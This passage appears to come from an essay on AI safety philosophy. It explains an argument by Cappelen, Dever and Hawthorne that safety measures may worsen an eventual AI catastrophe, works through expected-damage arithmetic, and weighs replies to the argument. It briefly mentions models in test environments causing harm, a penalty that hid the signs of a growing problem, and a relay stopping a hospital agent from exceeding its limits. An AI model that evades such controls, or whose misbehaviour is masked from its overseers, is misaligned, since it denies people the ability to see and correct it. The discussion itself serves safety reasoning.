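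Van de Poel treats the introduction of AI as an experiment on society and proposes asking whether the experiment is acceptable before asking whether the technology is. For Premise 3, whether the experiment is acceptable is a better question than whether people will notice every harm. An experiment whose worst result is a month of mixed-up appointments may be acceptable even with slow supervision.

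### The climber and the chalk

All of this assumes that stopping a small harm is good. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that doing so may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so if her friend hands it over, she will die instead of breaking an ankle.

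The argument about AI has the same structure.

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

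Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which an apparently sound argument leads to a conclusion hardly anyone will accept, that people shouldn't take AI safety measures. They ask which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make future scalpels more dangerous.

Numbers make the first premise easier to judge. Suppose the damage AI could do doubles every year, from 1 unit now. Without safety measures it fails in year 5, and with them in year 10:

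$$2^5 = 32, \qquad 2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

If failure is certain, safety measures multiply the damage by 32. But if they also reduce the chance of ever failing to 1 in 50, the expected damage is about 20 units, which is less than the 32 units expected without them. They break even when the chance of failure is 1 in 32, and do more harm than good at any higher chance. At 1 in 10, for example, the expected damage is about 102 units. So when damage grows this fast, the argument works even if failure is far from certain, and safety measures are worth taking only if they make failure very unlikely. If damage grew by a tenth each year instead of doubling, they would only have to bring the chance of failure below about 62 per cent.

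Cappelen and colleagues use the name "Optimism" for the hope of reducing the chance that far, and they raise three objections to it. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. It also requires ever greater precision, while careless force is enough to do damage. And if people use AI to improve safety, so that protection and danger grow together, one brief lapse is enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse causes a bigger one.

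These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect. They don't show that the chance of failure has to stay above 1 in 32 or any other figure, because they don't establish how often a lapse would happen when 10,000 deaths were possible. The first answer also applies to some safeguards more than others. A human reviewer can make a mistake every day, but the motor too weak to injure anyone depended on fallible people mainly when they chose and fitted it.

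A second group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call Holism, is based on more than the first failure. People might learn from that failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. Or the catastrophe might be inevitable, in which case it is still worth saving people before it happens. They illustrate the last reply with a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack will be bigger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that an attack on the village might have alerted the town. They consider the benefits of AI too speculative to gamble on. To the reply about learning, they answer that institutions learn slowly, and that if the argument holds for one climb, it holds again for the next.

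But if failure means 10,000 deaths, developers can learn a lot from smaller incidents before the first failure. None of the 2026 incidents killed anybody, and AISI concluded from its own that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Safety measures differ in whether they preserve such lessons. An alarm preserves them by reporting every small failure. Google's misapplied penalty removed the signs of a problem while the problem grew, and developers who trusted those signs would have gone on to build something more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues make the related point that money flows faster to AI that *seems* safe. Their argument is most persuasive against measures that make AI look safer.

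The remaining reply, Mitigation, accepts that AI systems will fail and tries to limit the damage. The paper answers that measures to limit damage also depend on fallible people, that nobody can undo deaths, and that these measures may themselves change when failures happen. If they make some failures happen earlier and others later, the later failures will outweigh the earlier ones, because damage grows so steeply with the AI's power. A footnote allows that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the level of power at which a failure might reach it.

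They also concede that some measures work in both ways. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely, and a climber who does fall can grab one on her way down, so she may land more softly even from a greater height. The relay that restricts the hospital's agent to one freezer in four is similar. It keeps the loss to a quarter of the vaccines whether the agent fails this year or in ten years, as long as the agent still can't bypass it by then.
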